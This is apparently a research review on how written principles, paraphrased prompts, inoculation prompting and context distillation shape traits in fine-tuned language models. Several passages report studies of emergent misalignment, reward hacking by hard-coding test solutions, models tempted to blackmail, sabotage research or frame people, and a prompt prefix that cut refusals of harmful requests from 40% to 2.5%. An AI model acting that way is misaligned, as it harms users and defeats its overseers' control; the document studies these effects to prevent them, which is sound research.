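- *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that learned invariance extended mildly to unfamiliar kinds of image, and recommends built-in invariance where it is critical.
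- *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) compared augmentation, built-in invariance and a penalty on differences between transformed copies as the test data moved away from the training data. Duan and Montúfar summarize the result: invariance from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, while the penalty kept it largely intact.

By analogy, a model trained on a hundred phrasings of honesty but only one of patience might still depend on the wording of the patience principle. A new phrasing of honesty should cause less trouble if it is close to several of the training phrasings. However, these image networks began with little or no knowledge of the transformation, whereas a language model has been trained on countless paraphrases before fine-tuning. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what augmentation can't do alone than about how a language model will behave.

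### How many wordings are enough?

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, asked how much of the benefit remains when a developer uses only a random subset S of a large group. They study estimates built from r basic functions. The invariant combinations of these functions form a smaller space of dimension r_inv. With n examples, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

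r_inv/n + r/(n|S|)

The first term is the error with the full group, and the second is the error added by using only a subset S. Once |S| reaches about r/r_inv, adding more transformations barely reduces the error. If r = 1,000 and r_inv = 50, about 20 transformations are enough, up to a constant factor, even if the group is infinite. A single random subset used for every task needs to be larger by a logarithmic factor. Exact invariance requires many more transformations, and for a sufficiently flexible class of functions it requires the whole group.

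A simpler calculation gives the corresponding trade-off for a pool of wordings. Let μ be the strength of the attribute that the developer wants, such as the proportion of responses that point out a serious flaw. Suppose that example i, which the generator writes under wording k, has strength

μ + b + u_k + e_i

Here b is the average drift of the wordings, u_k is wording k's deviation from that average, and e_i is the noise in a single example. The u_k have mean zero and standard deviation s_w, the e_i have mean zero and standard deviation s, and all are independent. Statisticians call this a one-way layout, and Chen, Dobriban and Lee list it among the models to which augmentation may apply.

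If the n examples divide equally among K wordings, the average strength in the data differs from μ by b, plus the mean of the u_k, plus the mean of the e_i. Squaring this sum and taking its expected value removes the cross terms, because the random parts are independent with mean zero. The variance of a mean of K independent values is the variance of one value divided by K, so

expected squared error = b² + s_w²/K + s²/n

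The three terms resemble those in *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), which bounds the gap between training and test performance. Its terms are the distance between the original and augmented data, the model's dependence on its particular training examples, and the model's sensitivity to the choice of augmentations.

Take s_w = 0.10, s = 0.5 and n = 1,000. A standard deviation of 0.5 is what a yes-or-no trait has when it appears in half of the responses. The noise term is then 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, and the wording term is 0.01/K. With no average drift, the errors are:

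| Wordings (K) | Wording term | Noise term | Total squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01000 | 0.00025 | 0.01025 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.00100 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 | 0.00035 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00026 | 0.016 |

The wording term equals the noise term at K = 40 wordings. Going from one wording to 40 cuts the typical error by 0.079, while going from 40 to 1,000 cuts it by only another 0.006. The two terms are equal when K = n·s_w²/s², so this number of wordings rises with the size of the dataset and would be 4,000 with 100,000 examples.

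More wordings do not reduce the drift term. Compare a pool of 100 generated paraphrases with one wording drawn at random from a set that a developer has checked by hand. Suppose the checked set has no average drift but the same spread s_w. The pool has the smaller error if

b² + 0.0001 + 0.00025 < 0.01 + 0.00025

which means b² < 0.0099, or an average drift below about 0.0995. The pool therefore wins unless its paraphrases shift the trait by roughly ten percentage points on average. If the single wording comes from the same source as the pool, both have the same average drift and the pool always wins.

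The formula describes the average strength in the training data, not whether that strength stays the same across wordings. If the generator is frank in 90% of responses under one visible wording and in 50% under another, the data can still average exactly the intended 70%. The formula therefore fits best when the wordings are hidden and the model receives only the blend of responses. It also assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of its data.

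### Do paraphrases meet the assumptions?

Rephrasing in general does not form a group, because two different sentences can have the same paraphrase, and the original can't then be determined from the paraphrase alone. Small changes also accumulate. "AI should be honest" can become "AI should not deceive users" and then "please don't share false information". Each step looks modest, but the last sentence covers much less than the first. An orbit that included every chain of paraphrases would have no clear boundary.

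Augmentation can reduce variance even when the transformations don't form a group. Chen, Dobriban and Lee note that most of their basic result holds for any set of transformations that leaves the data distribution unchanged, including image crops, which have no inverse. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) requires only a distribution over the forms each example can take. For the classifiers it studies, augmentation averages the features of the altered copies and penalizes variation among them. Gerken and Kessel's ensemble proof, by contrast, requires that each transformation only reorder the augmented training set. The numbered shifts of a fixed pool meet this condition, but open-ended rephrasing doesn't.

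Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, prove that augmentation can increase the variance of non-linear estimates even when the data distribution is exactly invariant. They give an example from ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients. In another regression with very many dimensions, making a fixed number of copies in advance caused the error to grow without limit as the number of dimensions approached the number of augmented examples. Making copies in advance is common in language processing because rephrasing is expensive. The fall in variance is therefore guaranteed for simple averages such as the one in the formula, but not for everything a large network computes from its data.

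The formula also treats the wordings as independent draws, which is doubtful when one model writes them all. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models asked to paraphrase their own paraphrases soon settled into short cycles of repeated text. Changing the model, the prompt or the randomness of sampling did not prevent this. Paraphrasing the original sentence each time may give more variety, but the model's tendencies could still skew all the versions in the same way.

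If the deviations of any two wordings have correlation ρ, the wording term becomes

s_w²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.1 and K = 100, it is 0.00109 instead of 0.00010, which is about what nine independent wordings would give. No pool with this correlation, however large, could do better than ten independent wordings. Returns still diminish, but they do so sooner, and the count of 40 is too optimistic. A shared deviation also acts exactly like drift, so a developer should look for different sources of phrasing before generating more wordings with one model.

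Examples may also be correlated. A developer could obtain 1,000 examples by having the generator answer 100 requests under ten wordings each. Suppose differences between requests account for 0.15 of the noise variance of 0.25. The noise term is then 0.15/100 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.0016, more than six times the value for 1,000 separate requests. Huang and colleagues likewise treat transformed copies of one observation as dependent. Pairing each new wording with a new request avoids this increase in noise.

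Finally, a developer rarely has to choose a wording at random. The canonical text, meaning the version the developer wrote and tested, may produce better data than a typical paraphrase. Fu and colleagues, for example, chose the most effective of their safety prompts after finding large differences between them. If data from the canonical text misses the intended strength by c, its squared error is c² + s²/n, and a pool does better only if

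b² + s_w²/K < c²

Suppose c = 0.03, and a pool of 100 independent wordings has the same spread as before. With an average drift of 0.05, the pool's squared error is 0.00285, compared with 0.00115 for the canonical text. With a drift of 0.02, the pool's error falls to 0.00075, and the pool is better. So the argument for using a pool instead of one random phrasing still holds, but there is no general argument for using a pool instead of a carefully chosen text. The theory doesn't give values for b or c, so a developer would have to estimate both from the responses the generator writes.

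## Does a fixed prompt tie a trait to its wording, and does rephrasing free it?

After release, a model may no longer receive the prompt wording it was trained with, because a user may supply no system prompt and a business may write its own. Several research groups have measured what happens to a trained trait when the prompt changes. Most of them wanted to stop bad traits from spreading, so applying their results to a value such as honesty takes some care.

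### Why a constant phrase carries no penalty

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly when the pattern is present than under varied prompts without it. The pattern can be a sentence, a format or a topic.

Fine-tuning can produce this because the loss covers only the inputs in the training data. If every example contains the same wording w₀, training minimizes

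L(θ) = −average over (x, y) of log pθ(y | w₀, x)

The model's behaviour without the prompt, pθ(y | x), does not appear in this formula, so a model that is frank everywhere can have the same loss as one that goes back to flattering when w₀ is removed. Pre-training and the details of the training algorithm determine which of these models results. Adding wordings makes it harder to fit the data phrase by phrase, as in the toy model of cue weights.

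When a principle works well as a prompt, training with it can also change the model's general behaviour less, because the prompt already produces most of the desired behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between a frank and a flattering answer about the bakery's business plan, and picks the frank one with probability p. The loss on a frank training example is −log p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of frankness is −(1 − p). If the model is frank 60% of the time without a principle, the slope is −0.40. If the "deeply committed to honesty" prompt raises the rate to 95%, the slope is −0.05, so training pushes the model towards frankness an eighth as strongly.

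Varying the prompt can have different effects depending on whether its meaning also varies. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) trained models on a card game in which the prompt gave the jack, queen and king different values from one example to the next. The right answer changed with the prompt, so a model had to use the instruction to get it. According to the paper, a model trained with one unchanging prompt can instead memorize the instruction as a constant. When the prompts are paraphrases of one another, the right answer stays the same, so the model practises producing the behaviour without any particular phrase.

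### Inoculation prompting

Most of the evidence on visible wordings comes from research on inoculation prompting, which developers can use when training data teach a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes the request afterwards, and the model then shows that trait less. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method independently.

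In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" used capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues added requests such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to keep models from learning to cheat on programming tasks. Across four settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour without losing much of the ability the data were meant to teach.

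In the Spanish example, the capitals survived even though they had appeared under the same fixed sentence as the Spanish. If the model had tied everything to that sentence, both traits would have disappeared when the sentence was removed. Inoculation is meant to hold back only the trait that the prompt requests, whereas conditionalization to a fixed sentence can hold back every trait in the data. Riché and Warncke asked how much of the reported success of inoculation is really due to conditionalization.

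### Fixed, irrelevant and rephrased prompts in seven setups

Riché and Warncke rebuilt seven experimental setups from the two original papers, using Qwen 2.5 models. In each, they trained with several kinds of prompt and then tested the model under a different prompt or none:

- One fixed inoculation prompt, which requested a trait in the data.
- Rephrasings of that prompt, usually several thousand. For two small datasets they used each rephrasing at most twice.
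- One fixed irrelevant prompt, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". They checked that these prompts did not bring out the traits before training.
- One neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

Four of the setups involve emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated ways. In these setups, the "wanted" trait is the narrow fault, which stands in for whatever a developer intends to teach, and the unwanted trait is the broader misbehaviour.

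| Setup | Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Irrelevant prompt | Fixed inoculation prompt | Many rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | French or poetic style / capitals, playfulness or scepticism | Suppressed some traits partly or fully | Suppressed both | Wanted trait mostly back, unwanted trait up slightly at most |
| Maths answers | Spanish / capitals, and the reverse | Strengthened the traits in ordinary chat | Suppressed both | Both came back |
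| Medical advice | Bad advice / emergent misalignment | One prompt partly suppressed the unwanted trait | Suppressed both | Wanted trait mostly back, unwanted trait only slightly suppressed |
| Insecure code | Insecure code / emergent misalignment | One prompt suppressed the unwanted trait | One of two prompts suppressed the unwanted trait | Unwanted trait fully back |
| Reward hacking | Gaming the stated criteria / emergent misalignment | Moderate suppression | Both prompts suppressed the unwanted trait | Unwanted trait mostly back |
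| Python exercises | Gaming the tests / emergent misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Online debate | Persuasiveness / toxicity | Reduced toxicity | Reduced toxicity most, on average | Inconclusive |

Trait distillation is the setup most similar to training from written principles. A model generated about 10,000 responses under a prompt that requested both traits, and Riché and Warncke then trained on those responses under a different prompt. When they used one fixed inoculation prompt, the wanted trait almost disappeared in tests without any prefix. It returned as they used more rephrasings, while the unwanted trait stayed low. They had expected both traits to return, as happened in most of the other setups with a clear result.

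The irrelevant prompts are the best evidence that a fixed phrase can act as a cue regardless of its meaning. A sentence about Venus gives a model no reason to answer in French, yet in trait distillation, training with such sentences as a prefix could completely suppress the traits when the prefix was removed. The suppression grew with the size of the dataset, so more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

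Small differences between neutral prompts also had an effect. In the insecure-code setup, the researchers trained some models with Qwen's default prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." These models showed significantly less emergent misalignment when tested with only the second sentence than when the test prompt matched the training prompt.

Some results don't fit this pattern. In the maths setup, irrelevant prompts helped Spanish and capitals carry over to ordinary chat, but made no difference on new maths problems, where both traits were already close to their maximum. When the researchers added citing sources as a wanted trait in the medical and debate setups, inoculation did not suppress it, and in the medical setup it made citing more common. Rephrasing then brought back only part of the unwanted trait. The researchers suggest that misaligned or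 toxic answers leave out citations, so suppressing those answers makes citations more common.

There are several reasons to treat the sizes of these effects as rough:

- Each data point comes from one training run with one random seed, on fairly weak models whose traits are often correlated.
- The Python setup produced no significant emergent misalignment. In the debate setup, the untrained model was already about four times as persuasive as the one in the original study (0.32 against 0.08), and training lowered its score instead of raising it.
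- Some inoculation prompts asked for exactly what the data taught, such as harmful medical advice. The model could then fit the data before training began, so such a prompt may have blocked learning in general. This is the extreme case of the 0.05 force in the bakery example.

Rephrasing could also reduce suppression because the new requests are weaker on average than the original, even if varying the wording doesn't change how the model uses it. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked how far the results depended on the particular rephrasings. The reply proposed training with ten prompts separately and then with all ten mixed at random. That comparison would help to settle the question, but Riché and Warncke had not run it. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect of inoculation prompting, by an amount that differs between setups, and that genuine inoculation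 accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

### Which column applies to honesty?

A developer using inoculation relies on a fixed sentence to keep an unwanted trait from appearing without it, so it is a failure when rephrasing the sentence brings the trait back. A developer trying to instil honesty, however, wants honesty to appear without its prompt.

Like an inoculation prompt, a visible honesty principle instructs the model to show a trait that is present in the training data. The relevant result from these experiments is therefore what happened to the requested trait, even though that trait was usually unwanted. A fixed prompt often suppressed it, so training under one fixed honesty principle could leave a model less honest without the principle than training on the same responses with no principle. Rephrasing the prompt largely reversed this suppression in the maths setup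 and the three emergent-misalignment setups with clear results, but hardly at all in trait distillation. The case for using a pool of visible honesty principles is therefore good but not uniform across setups.

The trait-distillation result may reflect the second mechanism. Every rephrasing of a request for playfulness still makes playful answers likely, so training pushes the model only weakly towards playfulness under any of them. A larger pool of rephrasings wouldn't help, because it would remove the model's dependence on one phrase but the prompt would still explain the answer. The prompts hadn't asked for French, so rephrasing only had to stop French from depending on a fixed phrase.

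A principle's content can matter as much as its presence. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models to admit factual errors, then measured whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt that told the model to admit factual errors made this broader honesty weaker than fine-tuning without it, while a prompt that gave the model a persona of "uncompromising honesty" made it stronger. The mechanism behind inoculation would predict the weaker result, because the first prompt describes exactly the behaviour in the data. But the second prompt also calls for honesty, and the same reasoning would not have predicted a gain. The paper concludes that the effect of a system prompt on generalization probably needs checking case by case.

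A fixed prompt may do more harm the narrower the training data is. A reply in the discussion of Riché and Warncke's results suggests that conditionalization may first weaken traits that the data show only indirectly, and leave the demonstrated behaviour more intact. This was a conjecture about emergent misalignment, but if it also holds for good traits, a developer who trains on frank business advice in the hope of instilling general honesty could lose the general honesty while the business advice still looks fine.

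### One neutral prompt or many different ones

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give firmer evidence, because they ran every training condition with three random seeds. They built six setups, each pairing a wanted trait with an unwanted one, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They called examples that showed both traits "mixed" and examples that showed only the wanted trait "clean".

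Their results support the claim that a fixed prompt can weaken a wanted trait, though less than in trait distillation. They trained on mixed examples with and without a fixed inoculation prompt, and tested under "You are a helpful assistant". In five of the six setups, the fixed prompt lowered the wanted trait's score by 2 to 14 points out of 100. In the sixth, where the wanted trait was French and the unwanted one was capital letters, French rose from 28 to 53.

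To test the effect of prompt variety, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used one dataset per setup, with 95% mixed and 5% clean examples, and changed only the prompts on the clean examples. The mixed examples always had the inoculation prompt. The clean ones had the inoculation prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", or a diverse set of prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. They then measured leakage, or how strongly the unwanted trait appeared under six kinds of test prompt that did not request it. All scores run from 0 to 100.

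| Unwanted trait | Leakage: inoculation prompt on all examples | Leakage: one neutral prompt on clean examples | Leakage: diverse prompts on clean examples | Wanted trait: one neutral prompt | Wanted trait: diverse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Capital letters | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
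| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 77.3 | 73.4 |
| Harmful financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 81.8 | 81.2 |

Using one neutral prompt on a twentieth of the examples cut average leakage by 10 points, and replacing it with diverse prompts cut it by another 8. The second reduction came mostly from capital letters and financial advice. For medical advice, the difference between one prompt and many was too small to distinguish from chance. The wanted trait averaged 77 when every example had the inoculation prompt. Using another prompt on some examples raised that average, but diverse prompts made no clear difference compared with a single one.

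These prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. The clean examples were split equally among four categories: neutral prompts such as "Be helpful", unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, such as careful financial guidance, and explicit instructions to reject the inoculation prompt. In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and left out one category at a time. Leakage rose by 1.5 points without the opposite requests and by 2.0 without the explicit rejections. The changes without the neutral prompts (0.5) or the unrelated facts (0.4) could have been chance. The neutral prompts are the category most like a pool of rewordings, so contrasts in meaning may have reduced leakage more than variety of phrasing did.

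The experiment does not show how many prompts a pool needs, because the researchers never varied the size of their lists. For each setup they had up to 50 neutral prompts, 1,000 unrelated facts and 1,000 opposite requests. But the comparison in the table used only about 250 clean examples per setup, split four ways, so at most about 175 different prompts can have been used. That is far fewer than the thousands of rephrasings that Riché and Warncke used, though the two pools served different purposes.

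In a separate test, the result depended heavily on the responses paired with the other prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the setup with French and capitals, and gave 90% of the examples French answers in capitals under the inoculation prompt. When the remaining 10% were ordinary French answers under other prompts, the French score in normal use was 69. When that 10% showed neither trait, the score was 2, about the same as before fine-tuning. For a developer teaching honesty, the examples without the principle therefore have to show honesty. Filling that part of the data with ordinary chat that doesn't call for honesty could tie honesty more closely to the principle.

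### How tightly one sentence can hold a trait

Models can learn to respond differently to two sentences that ask for the same thing. In the setup with French and capitals, the inoculation prompt was always "You write every response in ALL CAPS". After training with the full method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the model wrote about 91% of letters as capitals when given that sentence, but only 14% when given other requests for capitals. The clean examples had taught it to write normally under many other prompts, and it kept the capitals mainly for the exact wording it had seen in training.

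In an earlier write-up of the same work, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to sharpen this distinction by adding clean responses under rephrasings of the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait then fell sharply under new requests for it but stayed just as strong under the original wording, so the model was not treating paraphrases as interchangeable.

So a model pre-trained on many paraphrases may still become sensitive to wording if the training responses differ between phrasings. A developer might accidentally create such a difference, for instance by using the canonical text for the most carefully written examples and machine-made paraphrases for the rest.

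### Cues that survive rewording

Sentence structure is one cue that paraphrases often share. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris situated?" have the same template, while "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" has a different one.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 factual statements, such as which country a city belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own template. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.94 on the trained wording and 0.93 when synonyms replaced the key words. It also scored 0.93 when antonyms replaced them, although that reversed the meaning. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers put the same facts into a template from another subject area.

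The antonym result alone is weak evidence, since France is a natural completion for almost any sentence about Paris. The drop under another area's template is stronger evidence, because only the sentence around the facts had changed. The setup is also extreme, since ordinary data would rarely give each type of fact a single template. Larger models scored higher on restructured sentences from the same area, with scores of 0.53, 0.75 and 0.84 as size increased.

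Shaib and colleagues also put a familiar training instruction in front of 1,000 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The instruction came from a set of examples that contained no refusals, and adding it cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. When they used synonyms in the same template, the rate fell only to 36%, so in that test the exact words mattered more than the sentence structure.

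They recommend varying the syntax of training data within each subject area. In a pool of honesty principles, "You are deeply committed to honesty" and "You are firmly devoted to truthfulness" share hardly any content words but have the same structure. Swapping synonyms into one sentence could produce hundreds of such wordings and still leave that structure as a cue. A better pool would also include commands, questions, descriptions of past conduct and principles in the middle of longer passages.

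Even when the wording of training prompts varies, a model can tie a trait to the meaning they share. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited a dataset in which users ask for insecure code and explain, in many different phrasings, that they need it for educational purposes. An earlier study had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this dataset. Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts, like the training prompts, mentioned an educational purpose. They had no version with a single fixed explanation for comparison, so varying the wording may still have weakened the connection between the misbehaviour and the educational purpose somewhat.

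Another of their experiments used no special instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of recipes, of which the 20% for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The researchers saw no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of answers were misaligned when they asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. Every dish had a different name, so the model had generalized from the topic, which would still have been there however the recipes were reworded.

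A prompt's form can also matter more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with a fixed inoculation prompt, then brought back misaligned behaviour using harmless system prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was lower but still present when the model had written its own training responses or when the data included reasoning. The effect also depends on the model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a Qwen model and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721, in line with the low rate in the original study for that model and dataset.

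Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their harmful-advice setups. Even after training with diverse prompts, leakage was highest under test prompts built like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice", which differs by one word from "You give reckless financial advice". By analogy, a model trained under "You are deeply committed to honesty" might be franker than usual under "You are deeply committed to punctuality", and less frank when a business describes its assistant differently.

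The presence of a system prompt is also a shared cue, as in the toy model. Chat models receive special tokens that mark where a system prompt begins and ends, and these tokens are the same whatever the prompt contains. Riché and Warncke warn that a model trained with varied system prompts and tested with none will still partly condition its behavior on them. They expect shared meaning to have a similar but weaker effect, so training on many phrasings of one instruction may still confine a trait more than training on fully diverse data would. A developer who keeps principles visible therefore needs honest examples with no system prompt and others with system prompts unrelated to honesty.

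## Does varying the generator's instructions help when the trained model never sees them?

Deleting the principle from every training example avoids tying the attribute to the principle's wording. Randomizing the wording of a deleted principle therefore serves a different purpose from randomizing that of a visible one, and there is less evidence that it helps.

### How a deleted sentence reaches the trained model

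Suppose the developer draws wording w_k from the pool with probability π_k, the generator answers the request x, and the developer then deletes w_k. The training data consist only of requests and responses, and the responses follow the distribution

p̄(y | x) = Σ_k π_k p_G(y | w_k, x)

where p_G is the generator. Fine-tuning on these responses moves the trained model towards p̄ and uses nothing else about the pool. Two pools with the same p̄ would therefore produce the same model, apart from chance, even if they had no sentence in common.

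Suppose the generator questions the bakery's customer figure in 95% of its responses under "deeply committed to honesty" and in 55% under "please don't share false information". A model trained on data from one wording learns a rate near 95% or near 55%, depending on which wording the developer picked. An equal mixture gives about 75%. If the wordings were visible to the model, it could learn both rates and switch between them, but here its input doesn't indicate which wording produced each response. Mixing the wordings therefore averages out the generator's reactions to particular phrasings, which protects the developer from an unlucky choice of wording but gives up the benefit of a lucky one.

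Training on a mix of responses generated under two wordings averages how often the model is blunt, but it doesn't make every response moderately frank. Suppose 80% of responses open bluntly under the first wording and 20% under the second. In an equal mix, the chance that a response with a blunt opening came from the first wording is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, and the rest of the response will usually match. The model learns this pattern too, so it will be blunt in some responses and gentle in others.

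Varying instructions that the model never sees also gives it no practice with principles in its input. If a business later writes a sentence about honesty into the system prompt, the model's reaction to it comes from other training, and the number of wordings the generator was given doesn't directly affect it.

The responses also don't reveal which sentence the generator was given. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two language models infer principles from the same set of human preferences. One list emphasized understanding the user's concerns and relationships, and the other inviting elaboration and giving practical advice, yet the two lists predicted held-out preferences about equally well. If principles with different meanings can fit the same data, two paraphrases of one principle certainly can.

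Some methods pass on more than the text of the response. *RoDeL* (2026), which formalizes context distillation, describes two common losses. The first uses only the token the teacher sampled, while the second compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every possible next token. Under the second, the wording of a hidden prompt can raise the probability of words the teacher never wrote, so a developer who filters out responses that quote the prompt won't remove all of its phrasing.

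*Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how far different hidden contexts shift a teacher's likelihoods. For the 24 highest-ranked kinds of token, the average shift was 0.080 with a supportive instruction and 0.436 with a full solution to the problem. Largely the same tokens ranked highest and lowest across contexts, so the context changed the size of the shifts more than which tokens shifted. If rewording a principle works the same way, different wordings will mostly change the size of the shifts, and averaging handles such differences well. However, these contexts differed in content as well as phrasing.

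The text around the useful information also affects how the teacher guides the student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) kept the teacher's prompt but replaced the solution in it with one to a different problem. The teacher still pushed the student in a similar direction to when it had a correct solution (a cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means the same direction). The researchers attribute this to the teacher's style of reasoning, which the student had not learned.

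### The deleted instructions in "Teaching Claude Why"

The best evidence that a deleted instruction can change a trained value comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then had Claude generate similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model from Claude's own training worked even less well.

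Next, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while sampling responses, again kept only the responses that resisted, and deleted the instruction before training. The best instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 to 85 million tokens reduced it further, to about 1%.

Every response in both datasets avoided the bad action, so the gap between 15% and 3% must come from something else. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning in the responses, because those written under the instruction discussed the model's ethics and values more often. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, since some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. The mix of scenarios might explain part of it. When the model took the bad action without the instruction, the filter discarded the scenario along with the response,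 so the dataset generated without the instruction may have contained fewer of the hardest cases.

The instructions differed in content as well as wording. Six covered one subject each:

- leaving important decisions to humans
- being open about reasoning and limitations
- keeping to established rules and norms
- honesty
- admitting uncertainty
- objecting openly to unjust rules

The best one, "Conglomerate", combines material from all six and is longer than any of them. Its success is evidence for including more material in a single instruction, but it doesn't show whether paraphrasing that instruction would help.

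Kutasov and colleagues report no dataset that mixed responses from several instructions. If a mixture simply averaged the separate results, so that equal parts of data that gave 3% and 15% gave 9%, drawing instructions at random could never beat using the best one. A mixture could do better than the average if responses about honesty and responses about deference taught the model different things. Comparing Conglomerate with a random draw from the six shorter instructions would show whether the subjects need to appear together in one response or only somewhere in the dataset.

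The trained model did see another instruction, "Ruthless", so it isn't part of this comparison. It describes an AI that does whatever it takes to achieve its goals, and the researchers placed it before well-behaved responses during training. They report that this lowered misalignment further. This may be because a prompt that makes good behaviour unlikely leaves training with more to correct, as the slope calculation in the bakery example suggests.

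### The last text the generator reads

In a second dataset from the same project, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a response with part of the constitution in a hidden system prompt. A new instance of Claude then reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section better. Training on this dataset, which has only 3 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour on the same tests to about 1%.

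When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote responses, the rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. When they kept that step but left out a separate one that improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, within the margin of error. So the hidden text used for drafting did little by itself in this dataset, although a hidden instruction had worked well in the much larger one. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for this work and expect that newer models could merge some of the steps.

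Rewriting also affects which prompt would benefit from a pool of wordings. Suppose that wordings vary the strength of the attribute with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that rewriting preserves 30% of any deviation in the draft. With 40 drafting wordings, the variance they contribute is 0.3² × 0.01/40, or about 0.00002. A single rewriting prompt with the same spread contributes 0.01, more than 400 times as much. A developer who varies the drafting prompt but keeps one rewriting prompt would therefore be varying the wrong prompt. The 30% is invented, but the same general result holds whenever the final pass changes a response substantially.

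### Sixteen principles or one tuned text

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that harmlessness scores stayed level as they added principles. This is weak evidence about trained models, because they scored the revised responses and did not train a separate model for each number of principles. A difference would also have been hard to detect, because the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the researchers warn that their scoring model is less well calibrated at high scores. They state in a caption that more principles made the revisions more diverse, but in the main text they present this only as an expectation.

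The random draw probably helped the preference model, which ranked answers, more than it helped the model trained on generated text. Suppose the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 under one principle and 0.5 under another. A preference model trained on both labels learns a value near 0.7, the average of the two, whereas a model trained on two styles of text learns to produce both. This may be why Bai and colleagues found the preference model more robust with 16 principles than with one.

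Drawing from 16 principles didn't prevent stock phrases. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long against the preference model, it began to add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They then changed the content of some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Maiya and colleagues took the opposite approach and tuned one text for each character. Each of their 11 constitutions is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". The teacher worked from the whole list every time. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and adjusted the details after testing early models.

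To test how deeply the students had learned these characters, Maiya and colleagues took 500 user prompts and added eight different instructions to stop role-playing and answer as the model's real self. On average, a separate classifier identified the character from the response more often for the fine-tuned models than for models that had the character only in a system prompt, or models whose internal activations had been shifted towards the character. The system prompt was especially easy to override.

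In another test, the original model answered first in its usual voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The scores below measure how well the classifier recognized the character in the second answer, where 1 is perfect. "Introspection" refers to further training on the partly trained model's writing about itself and its conversations with itself.

| Student | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
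|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A single constitution that the trained model never sees can therefore produce a character that resists attempts to change it. Randomizing the teacher's instructions isn't necessary for that kind of robustness.

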